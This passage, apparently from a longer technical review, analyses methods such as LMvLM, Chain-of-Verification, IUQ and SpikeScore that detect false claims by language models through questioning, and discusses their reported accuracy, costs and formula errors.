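| GPT-3 and GPT-3 | 74.1 → 73.7 | 72.1 → 71.1 | 68.5 → 68.3 | 72.2 → 68.3 |
| ChatGPT and LLaMA-7B | 73.0 → 72.0 | 75.2 → 74.6 | 71.7 → 70.7 | 78.8 → 77.1 |

One entry corrects a likely misprint. Cohen and colleagues report an F1 of 77.7 for ChatGPT on Natural Questions, but their precision of 74.5 and recall of 74.9 imply 74.7. With the corrected figure, the average loss is 1.4 points and the largest is 3.9. With the printed figure, no loss exceeds 4.3 points.

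All twelve scores fell, so follow-up questions probably help a little. But many of the individual differences are too small to mean much. GPT-3 made about 200 false claims on LAMA, so one point of recall there corresponds to about two claims.

The comparison with a single examination also changes what the follow-up questions seem to do. Cohen and colleagues write that GPT-3's recall fell by 6% to 10% without follow-up questions. But compared with a single examination that included them, recall without them was higher on three of the four sets and lower only on PopQA, while precision was lower on all four, by 2.4 to 4.6 points. So the follow-up questions mainly kept GPT-3 from rejecting true claims, whereas they mainly helped ChatGPT catch false ones when it examined itself, adding 1.9 to 3.8 points of recall.

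This experiment can't establish that reading the answers is what makes follow-up questions useful. Removing the follow-up stage also removes one or two questions from the examination, and the same number of extra questions written at the start might have worked as well. A fair test would keep the total number of questions fixed.

The second stage raises F1 by a point or two but accounts for about two-thirds of the calls. An examination usually takes eight to ten calls, and without the second stage it takes three.

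### Fifty turns of chained questions

LMvLM examiners asked follow-up questions for fewer than two rounds on average, so a longer chain might achieve more. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested such chains on persona agents, which are language models that play a particular person and stand in for human participants in research.

A session opens with ten questions on topics such as birth year, children and work. For the next 40 turns the questioner, OpenAI's GPT-5, builds on the earlier answers. If the agent has a job, the questioner may ask for the company's name, then the job title, manager's name, office location and route to work. It is instructed to return to old claims in new wording and never to reveal a contradiction it has found. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks each answer against all the earlier ones.

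Kim and colleagues ran the same procedure on 63 people and on ten agents from each of eight groups. They score internal consistency as the harmonic mean of the share of answers that are free of contradiction and the share that address the question.

| Group | Free of contradiction | Substantive answers | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 86% | 0.90 |
| Nemotron | 97% | 71% | 0.81 |
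| Human Simulacra | 88% | 74% | 0.79 |
| Character.ai | 75% | 81% | 0.77 |
| DeepPersona | 98% | 62% | 0.76 |
| Personas by Li and colleagues | 97% | 60% | 0.73 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 98% | 38% | 0.53 |
| Consistent LLM | 96% | 20% | 0.31 |
| OpenCharacter | 54% | 11% | 0.16 |

People had the highest overall score, but five of the eight groups of agents contradicted themselves less often than people did. Those five scored lower because they gave more evasive or irrelevant answers. An examiner that only counts contradictions would have rated them more reliable than people. Long questioning works only if the examinee keeps giving definite answers.

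According to Kim and colleagues, chained questions expose contradictions that independent ones miss. They never tested the same agents with independent questions, so the claim remains unproven. Their best example is an agent that named its spouse, later said this person had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the year of the marriage. No two of these answers conflict, but they can't all be true. The example is a good reason to compare each answer with the whole record, but it is weaker evidence for chaining, because separate questions about the spouse and the wedding could have produced the same answers.

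They also ran single-topic sessions with one agent from each group. Average internal consistency was 0.69 in the standard procedure and between 0.59 and 0.64 in the single-topic sessions. Some agents became evasive, while others kept answering and contradicted themselves more. The result is tentative because there were only eight agents. Both procedures chain their questions, so it concerns depth on one topic rather than chaining.

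The results for people suggest that long examinations can produce contradictions even when the claims are true. The participants were describing their own lives, yet about 6% of their answers counted as contradictions, or roughly three per session. Some may be slips of memory or typing, and others mistakes by the checking model. If each answer about a true claim carried the same 6% risk, independently, an examination with seven questions would produce at least one apparent contradiction 35% of the time, and one with 49 questions would do so 95% of the time. An examiner that asks more questions must therefore also get better at dismissing contradictions unrelated to the claim.

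## What the examinee can see while it answers

In LMvLM, the examinee's claim remains in its context while it answers, so its answers depend partly on the claim and not only on what it learned about the subject in training.

If the examinee can see its original claim while it answers, it can mislead the examiner in two ways. It may fit its answers to a false claim, so that no contradiction appears and recall falls. It may also take a question as a hint that it made a mistake and abandon a true claim, which lowers precision. Isolated answering is meant to prevent both problems: the program puts each question to the examinee in a fresh session, where it cannot see the claim.

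### How one error leads to another

Language models tend to continue a text consistently with what came before, so one false statement can lead to others. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested this with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The sets covered whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of twelve flights allowed a journey between two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and gave their reasons afterwards. ChatGPT answered 39.9% correctly and GPT-4 only 16.6%.

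When the first word of an answer was wrong, the models made up reasons to support it. GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and stated that 13 × 745 = 9677, although the product is 9685. In a new session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Across the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67.4% of its false reasons as false in a new session, and GPT-4 recognised 87.0%.

The correct answer for every false reason was "no", so a model inclined to say "no" would have scored well without recognising any errors. That inclination can't fully explain the results, because the models' mistakes on the senator and flight questions were "yes" answers. Zhang and colleagues ran these checks only in new sessions, so their results don't show how often the models would have defended the same reasons with the original answer still in view.

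Telling the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the errors. They got every senator question right, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. Current models that reason before they reply should benefit in the same way. An examination partly undoes that benefit, because the claim is already in the context when the examinee starts to reason about the question. Even with step-by-step reasoning, 94.9% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false statement that it could separately recognise as false.

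Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how errors cluster in long answers from Qwen3, a family of open models. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the model with eight billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71, with about 50% of claims false after a false claim and 29% after a true one. The larger model still made fewer errors, and fewer in a row. Difficult topics could produce the same pattern, so Chakrabarti repeated the analysis on answers that contained both true and false claims. The effect remained, though errors may still cluster because some parts of an answer are harder than others.

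An intervention gives better evidence that the first error matters. Chakrabarti used a stronger model to guide adjustments to the word probabilities between a false claim and the next claim, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. Chakrabarti also tested semantic entropy, the Oxford method that groups repeated answers by meaning. The method's warning signal was 28% to 34% weaker for a false claim that followed another than for the first in a run. After one error, a model therefore tends to look more certain about the errors that follow. These preprint results come from one author's tests of fairly small models, and they concern continuous writing rather than questioning.

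The HALLUHARD conversations come closer to an examination, because the model can see everything it has written when it answers follow-up questions. Fan and colleagues counted how many false references from a model's first reply reappeared in later replies, but only for the research questions.

| Model | False references in first reply | Repeated later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
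| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Together, the models repeated 137 of 1,860 false references, or 7.4%. Reasoning had no consistent effect, as GPT-5.2 repeated fewer references with it and GPT-5 repeated more. The simulated user asked ordinary follow-up questions and did not challenge the references, so a model could stop mentioning one only because the conversation had turned to something else. A model might defend far more of them if an examiner asked about each one.

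### Standing firm and giving way

Cohen and colleagues compared LMvLM with a much blunter baseline. Immediately after the model made a claim, they asked it whether it was sure the claim was correct, and counted "No" as a rejection. They report precision and recall, which can be combined with the base rates to calculate how often each model withdrew a true claim. The table gives the range across the four question sets.

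| Model | False claims withdrawn | True claims withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18–36% | 1–12% |
| GPT-3 | 18–23% | 2–10% |
| LLaMA-7B | 14–38% | 12–25% |

ChatGPT and GPT-3 stood by most of their false claims and seldom withdrew true ones. When GPT-3 withdrew a claim, the odds that the claim was false rose by a factor of about 12 on LAMA and 2.3 on PopQA. When it stood by a claim, those odds barely changed, with factors of 0.83 and 0.86. LLaMA-7B's replies on PopQA gave no useful evidence, because it withdrew 14.2% of its false claims and 14.4% of its true ones.

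This baseline uses neutral wording, and more pressure may make a model change its answer more often. *Are You Sure?* (2023) presents the FlipFlop experiment, in which a simulated user challenges a model's answer and the model then confirms or changes it. The mildest challenge was "Are you sure?" In others, the user disagreed outright, reported that a teacher had called the answer wrong, or claimed to have a doctorate in linguistics. The challenges lowered accuracy. The experiment included only tasks on which the model initially beat random guessing by more than five percentage points, because a model that is guessing has little accuracy to lose.

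None of these challenges contains evidence about the question, so a model that changes a correct answer is responding to the pressure alone. Loaded questions from an examiner may apply similar pressure, but the FramingQA results on loaded wording don't measure how often a model drops a correct answer after a challenge. The withdrawal rates in the table come from 2023 models, and later training may have raised or lowered them.

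### Hiding the original text

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model draft an answer, write questions to check it, answer those questions and then rewrite the draft. They compared answering the questions with and without the draft in view. The checking resembles an examination in which one model is both examiner and examinee, though it produces a corrected text rather than a verdict.

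For example, a chatbot listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. The checking question was where she was born, and the answer was Chicago, so the final list left her out.

The model answered the checking questions in three different setups. In the joint version, it wrote the questions and answers in a single pass, with the draft in view. In the two-step version, it answered all the questions together in a new prompt without the draft. In the factored version, which is isolated answering, each question had its own prompt, so the model could see neither the draft nor its other answers.

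| Task | Measure | No checking | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People by profession and birthplace | Precision | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories | Precision | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% |
| Questions with several answers | F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | not tested | 0.48 |
| Biographies | Supported facts | 55.9% | 60.8% | not tested | 63.7% |

Precision here means the share of listed names that are correct. Hiding the draft improved the result on all four tasks, but on three of them, checking with the draft visible already gave most of the gain over no checking. So questions can expose errors even when the model sees its draft.

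The table doesn't establish whether the questions also need separate prompts. The first task had only 56 test questions, and the averages imply that the final lists contained, in total, about 21 correct and 38 wrong names in the two-step version, compared with 21 correct and 44 wrong in the factored version. All the results come from Llama 65B, an early model without chat training.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also report that only about 17% of the names in the original lists on the first task were correct, while the model answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. This difference is weaker evidence for isolation than it looks, because naming politicians born in a particular city is harder than giving the birthplace of a named politician. The model would probably have done better on the checking questions even without isolation.

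A question can also reveal the claim in the new session, as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" does and "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" does not. When the model answered each question separately on the category lists, precision was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions, a small gap for a set of 55 test questions. With the draft in view, precision was 15% for both, as expected if the draft had already revealed the claim. The researchers also saw ChatGPT tend to agree with claims in yes-or-no questions, whether right or wrong, but they give only a few examples.

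When the model also compared each answer with the draft in a separate step before rewriting, the share of supported facts in the biographies rose from 63.7% to 71.4%, a larger gain than hiding the draft had brought. LMvLM already includes such a step, because the examiner sees both the claim and the answers. The examiner can therefore still compare them if the claim is hidden from the examinee.

Isolation prevents the model from copying its earlier answers, but a model that makes an error consistently can repeat it in every fresh session. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data, Chain-of-Verification may confirm a wrong answer.

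### IUQ: questioning a long answer

Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification (IUQ) applies isolated answering to a text with many claims. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) starts from the observation that a long answer seldom contradicts itself, because the model writes each sentence to fit those before it. If the model gets a person's profession wrong at the start, it may invent an entire career to match.

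The same model does all the work, in five steps:

1. It writes five long answers to the same request, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. It splits each answer into single claims.
3. For each claim, it writes up to three questions whose answers the claim contains.
4. In a separate session, it answers each question three times. This session contains the original request but none of the long answer.
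5. It compares the new answers with the claim and all the claims before it, and estimates what percentage of the material is contradictory.

The average contradiction gives the claim's faithfulness,

F = 1 − (X₁ + … + Xₙ) / n

where n is the number of questions about the claim and X is the estimated contradiction for each question, from 0 to 1. A claim has a faithfulness of 1 if none of the answers conflict with it or with the earlier claims.

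Fan, Duan and Xu illustrate this with Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Llama 3.3 wrote a biography that called him an Irish architect and invented a firm, a tower and two awards for him. All eleven claims in it were false. When asked separately for his profession, the model answered architect once and civil engineer twice. It rated the contradictions at 0.5, 1 and 1. The claim's faithfulness is 1 minus their average of 0.83, or 0.17.

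The example also shows how rough these ratings are. The answer "architect" agrees with the claim, yet the model rated it as half contradictory. If the model had rated it zero, the faithfulness would have been 0.33. The conclusion would have been the same here, but such mistakes could make a true claim look doubtful.

IUQ combines this result with the claim's support S, which is the share of the five long answers that back it up. Three of the five biographies supported the claim that Byrne was an architect, so S was 0.60. The claim looked fairly credible from agreement alone, but the answers to the separate questions cast doubt on it.

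The method also lets an unfaithful claim count against those that follow. The weight W for claim number i is

W = (1 − Fᵢ) + (1 − Fᵢ₋₁)e^(−λ) + (1 − Fᵢ₋₂)e^(−2λ) + …

where λ sets how quickly the influence of earlier claims fades. The printed formula for uncertainty is then

U = S × W

This formula appears to be wrong. Uncertainty should rise with contradiction and fall with support. W makes it rise with contradiction, but S makes it rise with support too. For a first claim, W is 1 − F, so the architect claim has an uncertainty of 0.60 × 0.83 = 0.50. If only one of the five biographies had supported it, the uncertainty would be 0.20 × 0.83 = 0.17. Less support would make the claim look more certain, the opposite of what Fan, Duan and Xu describe in their text.

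Reading U as confidence doesn't fix the problem, because contradictions would then raise confidence. A plausible correction is to replace S with 1 − S, which gives 0.33 for the architect claim and 0.67 for the claim with less support. The good results below suggest that the program did not use the formula as printed. Anyone who wants to use IUQ should check the published code first.

### What the questions add

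Fan, Duan and Xu tested IUQ on biographies of 50 people from FActScore and on 50 topics from LongFact, such as the Watts riots and the Kepler space telescope. GPT-4o judged whether each claim was true by comparing it with Wikipedia. When GPT-4o was also the model under test, the two sets produced 9,035 claims, 20,387 questions and 61,161 answers.

The table gives the AUC, which here measures how well IUQ and S alone rank true claims above false ones.

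| Model | Biographies, S alone | Biographies, IUQ | Topics, S alone | Topics, IUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.732 | 0.748 | 0.705 | 0.733 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.819 | 0.847 | 0.736 | 0.749 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.875 | 0.714 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.901 | 0.932 | 0.791 | 0.806 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.820 | 0.867 | 0.656 | 0.689 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.880 | 0.913 | 0.733 | 0.743 |
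| Average | 0.833 | 0.864 | 0.723 | 0.740 |

The questions helped every model on both sets, but the average gain was only 0.031 for biographies and 0.017 for topics. Most of the method's accuracy comes from comparing the five long answers. The best competing method, which arranges claims and answers in a network, averaged 0.841 for biographies and 0.714 for topics, and it matched IUQ on GPT-4o's biographies. The paper is from 2026, but the models are from 2024 and early 2025.

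Contradictions were more common in the biographies, many of which concern little-known people. Mistral's average faithfulness was 0.679 on the biographies and 0.911 on the topics, while GPT-4o's was 0.927 and 0.974. This kind of questioning relies on contradictions, so it can catch fewer errors in a model that rarely contradicts itself.

Removing the influence of earlier claims lowered the average across four models only slightly, from 0.856 to 0.849 on biographies and from 0.738 to 0.733 on topics. Letting the penalties accumulate without fading lowered the averages to 0.812 and 0.727, which is worse than removing the influence of earlier claims entirely.

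In another test, Fan, Duan and Xu compared the separate answers with the claims that came after the one in question instead of those up to and including it. The averages across all six models were 0.846 and 0.731, about halfway between S alone and the full method. They take this as confirmation that models invent claims to fit earlier text. But the altered version also leaves out the claim being tested, which could explain the whole difference, because an answer about Byrne's profession is most likely to contradict the sentence that states his profession.

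None of these tests had the model answer the same questions with the biography in view, so the results show that adding questions helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from hiding the biography. Chain-of-Verification makes that comparison more directly, though with a much older model.

Fan, Duan and Xu report that the three extra stages add 47.3% to the network method's token count. That count includes checking every claim against Wikipedia, which a user without a reference text would skip. Without this check, the extra stages add about 81%. Nearly two-thirds of the added tokens come from estimating contradictions, and only about a quarter from the isolated answers.

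### Examining without confrontation

With isolated answering, the examinee sees only the latest question. The examiner can still ask follow-up questions because the program can show it the whole record, but each follow-up must make sense without the rest of the conversation. The examiner can no longer confront the examinee with two of its own statements and ask which is right.

What the examinee can see matters when an apparent contradiction is really a misunderstanding. If two people share a name, the examinee may describe one in its claim and the other in a fresh session. Both statements can be true, and a single question that shows the examinee both could clear up the conflict. Including the original request, as IUQ does, reduces this risk only if the request identifies the person.

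What the examinee can see also matters when a question has several right answers. Llama 3.3 falsely claimed that Byrne had won a President's Award of Excellence in Architecture. When asked separately what award he had received, it named two other medals. A person can win several awards, so these answers barely conflicted with the claim, and the claim's faithfulness score was fairly high, at 0.72. The examiner could ask about the President's Award by name, but that would reveal the claim and could lead the model to agree.

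Losing the chance to confront the examinee may not matter much for factual questions, because ChatGPT and GPT-3 often stood by their errors when asked if they were sure. An examiner could also use both methods, asking open questions in fresh sessions first and showing the examinee any conflict only at the end. Pressure and copying would then not affect the earlier answers, and the program could collect the first batch in parallel. The last reply would need more caution because, as in LMvLM, the examinee might defend an error or give up a true claim.

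## How answers become a verdict

In LMvLM, the examiner reads the answers and reaches a verdict without a formula for counting or weighing contradictions. It has to judge how serious a contradiction must be to reject the claim, and it may also draw on its own knowledge of the subject.

ChatGPT applied its standard inconsistently when it examined itself. It rejected its claim that "I'm in the Mood for Dancing" was written by Ben Findon because its answers named two co-writers, but it accepted its claim that "the producer" of *Precious* was Lee Daniels, although its answers named five other producers. If anything, "the producer" suggests a single person more strongly than "written by" does.

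Some conflicts appear only when the examiner combines several answers. In the examination about the octahedron, the examinee answered that the shape has eight faces, twelve edges and eight vertices. For any convex polyhedron, vertices minus edges plus faces must equal 2, but these numbers give 4. The examiner did not detect the conflict and accepted the false claim of eight vertices. Cohen and colleagues write that further analysis would be needed to establish whether examiners use the answers in their decisions.

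### When the examiner does not decide

If an examiner replies without giving a verdict, for example by calling the evidence insufficient, LMvLM treats the reply as a rejection. Cohen and colleagues searched for "correct", "incorrect" and other phrases such as "true", "false" and "is not correct", but matching words is crude. A simple search would count "not entirely correct" as an acceptance, because it contains "correct" and none of the listed negative phrases.

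Unclear verdicts made up 9% to 15% of all verdicts but a much larger share of rejections. The reported precision, recall and base rates can be used to calculate how many claims each examiner rejected in single examinations, averaged over the four question sets.

| Examiner and examinee | Claims rejected | Claims with an unclear verdict | Unclear verdicts as a share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
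| ChatGPT and ChatGPT | 33% | 14.8% | 45% |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3 | 34% | 9.1% | 27% |
| ChatGPT and LLaMA-7B | 51% | 10.3% | 20% |

When ChatGPT examined itself, nearly half of the rejections came from the default rule. The share would be smaller if Cohen and colleagues counted unclear verdicts before searching for the extra phrases.

Treating unclear verdicts as rejections can only raise recall, because it catches false claims that would otherwise be missed. It also rejects more true claims. Precision rises if the unclear claims are false more often than the claims the examiner explicitly rejects, and falls if they are false less often.

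When ChatGPT examined itself, rejecting claims with unclear verdicts raised average recall from 51% or less to about 75%. At most 6.5% of all claims were true but wrongly rejected. Even if all of these had unclear verdicts, the remaining claims with unclear verdicts, 8.3% of all claims, must have been false. More than half of the claims with unclear verdicts were therefore false, compared with 36% of all claims. Precision was about 80% with this rule and could have been anywhere from 65% to 100% without it.

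So ChatGPT's failure to decide was a useful sign of error. The same can't be shown for the other two pairings, where nearly all the unclear verdicts could have been on true claims that were wrongly rejected.

A program can put these cases in a third group. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) uses a judge that compares a passage from a model's response with a reference text and may reply "yes", "no" or "neutral". An examiner with a third option could pass undecided claims to a person. For ChatGPT, that person would have had to check about 148 of every 1,000 claims. There appears to be no newer count of unclear verdicts for LMvLM. Current models probably follow the requested format more reliably, but an examiner that always answers "correct" or "incorrect" may still be uncertain.

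### How many contradictions should it take?

A simple model shows what happens if the examiner rejects a claim after a single contradiction. Suppose each question exposes a contradiction with probability *p* = 0.3 when the claim is false and *q* = 0.03 when it is true. The contradictions in the second case come from mistaken answers or misunderstandings. If the examiner asks *n* questions and the answers are independent, the chances of at least one contradiction are

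false claim: 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

true claim: 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

In an invented example, the examiner asks seven questions, about the average for ChatGPT examining itself, and rejects 92% of false claims and 19% of true ones. Nobody has measured these probabilities for LMvLM.

The table also shows what happens if the examiner waits for two or three contradictions. It uses two base rates, 20% and 54%, close to those of ChatGPT's claims on LAMA and PopQA.

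| Contradictions needed | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Precision at 20% | F1 at 20% | Precision at 54% | F1 at 54% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 92% | 19% | 54% | 0.68 | 85% | 0.88 |
| Two | 67% | 1.7% | 91% | 0.77 | 98% | 0.80 |
| Three | 35% | 0.1% | 99% | 0.52 | over 99% | 0.52 |

When only a fifth of the claims are false, nearly half of the rejections made after a single contradiction are mistakes, and requiring two contradictions gives a better F1. When more than half are false, one contradiction is enough. An examiner that always requires the same number will therefore be too strict for some examinees and too lenient for others. The LMvLM prompts don't specify how many contradictions to require or what share of claims to expect to be false.

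Adding questions also makes a single contradiction weaker evidence. With one question, a false claim is ten times as likely as a true one to produce a contradiction, but with seven questions it is only 4.8 times as likely to produce at least one.

### Why the answers are not independent

The model that made the claim also answers the questions about it, so it may repeat the mistaken belief behind the claim or copy its earlier answers. Cohen and colleagues suggest that in many failed examinations, the examinee held a large set of false beliefs that were consistent with one another.

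Questioning catches far fewer false claims if some of them never produce contradictions. Suppose each question has a 0.5 probability of exposing any given claim among 60% of the false claims, and zero probability for the other 40%. The average is still 0.3 per question, but seven questions now catch 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁷), or just under 60% of the false claims, instead of 92%. Asking more questions cannot raise that share above 60%.

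Contradictions about true claims may cluster too, for instance when the examinee confuses two people with the same name. If each question has a 0.5 probability of producing a contradiction for 6% of true claims and never produces one for the rest, the average probability is still 0.03. But seven questions then lead the examiner to reject about 6% of true claims instead of 19%. In this example, dependence between the answers lowers recall but raises precision from 54% to 71% at a base rate of 20%.

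An examiner who finds in a trial that one question exposes 30% of false claims cannot predict from that how many seven questions will expose. To learn whether asking more questions would help, the examiner has to put all seven to the same claims.

### Voting over three examinations

Cohen and colleagues also ran three examinations of each claim and rejected it if at least two ended in rejection. An unclear verdict still counted as a rejection, so two unclear verdicts were enough to reject a claim that no examination had found false.

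If each examination rejects a particular claim with probability *r*, and the votes are independent, a majority rejects it with probability

3*r*² − 2*r*³

For *r* = 0.7 this gives 0.78, and for *r* = 0.2 it gives 0.10. Voting makes the more likely verdict even more likely, so it helps catch false claims that the examiner usually rejects. But if the examiner rejects a false claim only 40% of the time, voting lowers the probability of rejection to 35%.

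The table compares the F1 of a single examination with that of the vote.

| Question set | GPT-3 and GPT-3 | ChatGPT and LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 74.1 → 79.3 | 73.0 → 78.1 |
| TriviaQA | 72.1 → 77.2 | 75.2 → 78.5 |
| Natural Questions | 68.5 → 78.0 | 71.7 → 78.7 |
| PopQA | 72.2 → 76.4 | 78.8 → 82.5 |

Voting added 3.3 to 9.5 points, and both precision and recall rose in all eight comparisons. It added more than the follow-up questions did, but it also roughly triples the number of calls.

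The three votes were not fully independent. They differed only in the follow-up questions, so a misleading first-round answer could affect all three. This may have influenced how often GPT-3 rejected true claims.

| Question set | Single examination | Vote | Expected from independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 4.8% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| TriviaQA | 5.1% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Natural Questions | 27.8% | 20.0% | 18.9% |
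| PopQA | 28.7% | 19.8% | 20.0% |

On LAMA and TriviaQA, voting hardly changed the number of true claims rejected, and the same happened when ChatGPT examined itself. The examiner was probably rejecting the same few claims each time, even with new follow-up questions. On Natural Questions and PopQA, GPT-3's mistaken rejections fell about as much as they would if the votes were independent, so many of them seem to have depended on which follow-up questions it happened to ask. Starting each examination with new opening questions might make voting more useful on the easier sets, but Cohen and colleagues did not test this.

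In a much stricter combination, the program first asked the examinee whether it was sure of its claim, and ran the three examinations only if it said no. The program therefore rejected a claim only if the examinee withdrew it and at least two of the three examinations rejected it. The reported results imply that this combination rejected only about 5% to 22% of false claims, compared with 71% to 84% for the majority vote alone. It also rejected fewer true claims, between 1% and 11% instead of 3% to 20%. Most false claims never reached the examiner because the models seldom withdrew them.

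### A score instead of a verdict

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how strong the evidence was. The number of votes for rejection gives a rough score from zero to three. IUQ's faithfulness score grades a claim by how far separate answers conflict with it. With a score, a user can choose a threshold that suits the base rate and how serious each kind of mistake is.

*Beyond In-Domain Detection* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpikeScore, which measures sudden changes during a long conversation. After a model answers a question, a program keeps prompting it from a fixed library of 40 prompts until the conversation contains 20 answers, including the original. The mildest prompt is "Great! Continue." Others ask for technical details, criticism or reflection, and the strongest call for revisions. The program starts with weak prompts to avoid forcing the model to abandon a correct answer.

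In one example, a question described a satirical musical about L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology. The model wrongly named *The Book of Mormon*. When prompted to reflect, it gave the right title, *A Very Merry Unauthorized Children's Scientology Pageant*, but one turn later went back to *The Book of Mormon*.

SpikeScore does not look for this contradiction in the text. A small classifier called SAPLMA reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and estimates the probability that each answer is false. If *S*ₖ is the estimate for answer number *k*, then

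SpikeScore = max |*S*ₖ₊₁ − 2*S*ₖ + *S*ₖ₋₁|

The expression inside the bars is the second difference, which measures how sharply the sequence bends at answer *k*. The maximum runs over every answer that has a neighbour on both sides, so *k* goes from 2 to 19. (Deng and colleagues write the range as starting from 1, but that would require a score before the first answer.) Three short sequences show how the second difference behaves.

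| Estimated probability that each answer is false | Second differences | SpikeScore |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4, −1.0, 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The first sequence jumps and falls back, so it gets a high score. The second rises just as far but steadily, so it scores zero. The third also scores zero, although the classifier rates every answer as very likely to be false, because SpikeScore uses only the sharpest change in the estimates and not their level. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the program classifies the original answer as false.

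### How well SpikeScore carries over

Ignoring the level makes sense when the classifier's estimates are unreliable. A classifier trained on one kind of question often fails on another, so Deng and colleagues trained theirs on each of six question sets in turn and tested it on the other five. The sets cover trivia, common sense, reading comprehension and mathematics. The table gives the average AUC for ranking false answers above true ones.

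| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA on the first answer alone | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| InterrogateLLM | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| ICR Probe, another classifier of internal activations | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| SpikeScore | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

On unfamiliar questions, SAPLMA was little better than guessing, but the changes in its score over the conversation were informative. SpikeScore had the highest average for all four models, although it led ICR Probe by only 0.001 on the smallest model. In a separate test where the models answered using retrieved documents, SpikeScore's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.87.

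Deng and colleagues also derive a lower limit for how well the score separates false answers from true ones. Call the average SpikeScore of true answers 1 unit. The limit assumes that false answers average at least 2 units, with standard deviations of at most 0.2 for true answers and 0.5 for false ones. The average difference between a false and a true answer is then at least 1, with a variance of at most 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far below its average, gives

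P(false answer scores higher) ≥ 1² / (1² + 0.29) ≈ 0.775

The inequality holds for distributions of any shape, but its assumptions come from measurements with Llama 3.1 8B on the same question sets used for testing. The result is therefore not guaranteed to hold for a new model or a new kind of question.

The signal persisted through several attempts to suppress it. When the researchers instructed the models never to contradict the user or point out mistakes, the AUC changed by less than 0.02 for all four models, apparently because the models stopped following the instruction after four or five turns. The AUC also stayed about the same in two models that had received extra training to remain consistent in conversation. Changing which prompts the program picked from the library moved the AUC by less than 0.03, though the researchers tested this with only two models and one pair of question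 sets.

The AUC usually levelled off after 15 to 20 turns and then declined slightly. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the fact that conversations that begin with a true answer eventually go wrong too.

SpikeScore needs access to a model's internal activations, which companies generally don't provide for their closed models. A simpler version replaces the classifier with the probabilities of the generated words and needs no training. Its average AUC was lower, between 0.67 and 0.72. Not every provider reveals these probabilities either, and Cohen and colleagues could not obtain them for ChatGPT in 2023. All the tests used fairly small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

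SpikeScore also lacks an examiner that adapts its questions to the answers. It would use the same prompts for a claim about a Roman emperor and one about a film producer, so none would ask whether any portrait shows Augustus with a beard. A model that steadily repeats a false answer for 20 turns may produce no spike. The score doesn't identify which part of a long answer is wrong. Deng and colleagues did not compare SpikeScore with LMvLM, so their results don't show whether 20 standard prompts reveal more than seven questions written for the claim.

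## Accuracy on factual questions

In the 2023 experiments, examiners that voted over three examinations caught about three-quarters of the false claims, and about five out of six claims they rejected were false. These figures are averages over three pairings of models and four sets of questions. The results are dated because newer models have replaced the ones tested, but they appear to be the only direct measurements of LMvLM's accuracy.

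### Questions and labels

Cohen and colleagues drew 1,000 random questions from each of four public datasets. LAMA covers simple facts, TriviaQA covers trivia, and Natural Questions contains queries from real users. PopQA turns stored facts into questions, such as who wrote the screenplay for *Smile*. The models had to answer from memory, without a reference text or a list of choices.

A program labeled each claim true if it contained the answer in the set's key or a listed alias, such as "FC Tottenham" for "Tottenham Hotspur", and false otherwise. Cohen and colleagues then read all the claims marked false and corrected the labeling mistakes.

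They don't mention a similar review of the claims marked true. The search would mark a claim that the Louvre is in Paris, Texas, as true because it contains "Paris". The score would then count the examiner as wrong for rejecting the claim and right for accepting it. Such cases are probably rare among short factual answers, but nobody has counted them.

Cohen and colleagues also removed ambiguous and unclear claims, and did not report how many. This makes the labels more reliable, but makes the test easier than checking a chatbot's ordinary output, which still contains unclear claims.

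### The rival methods

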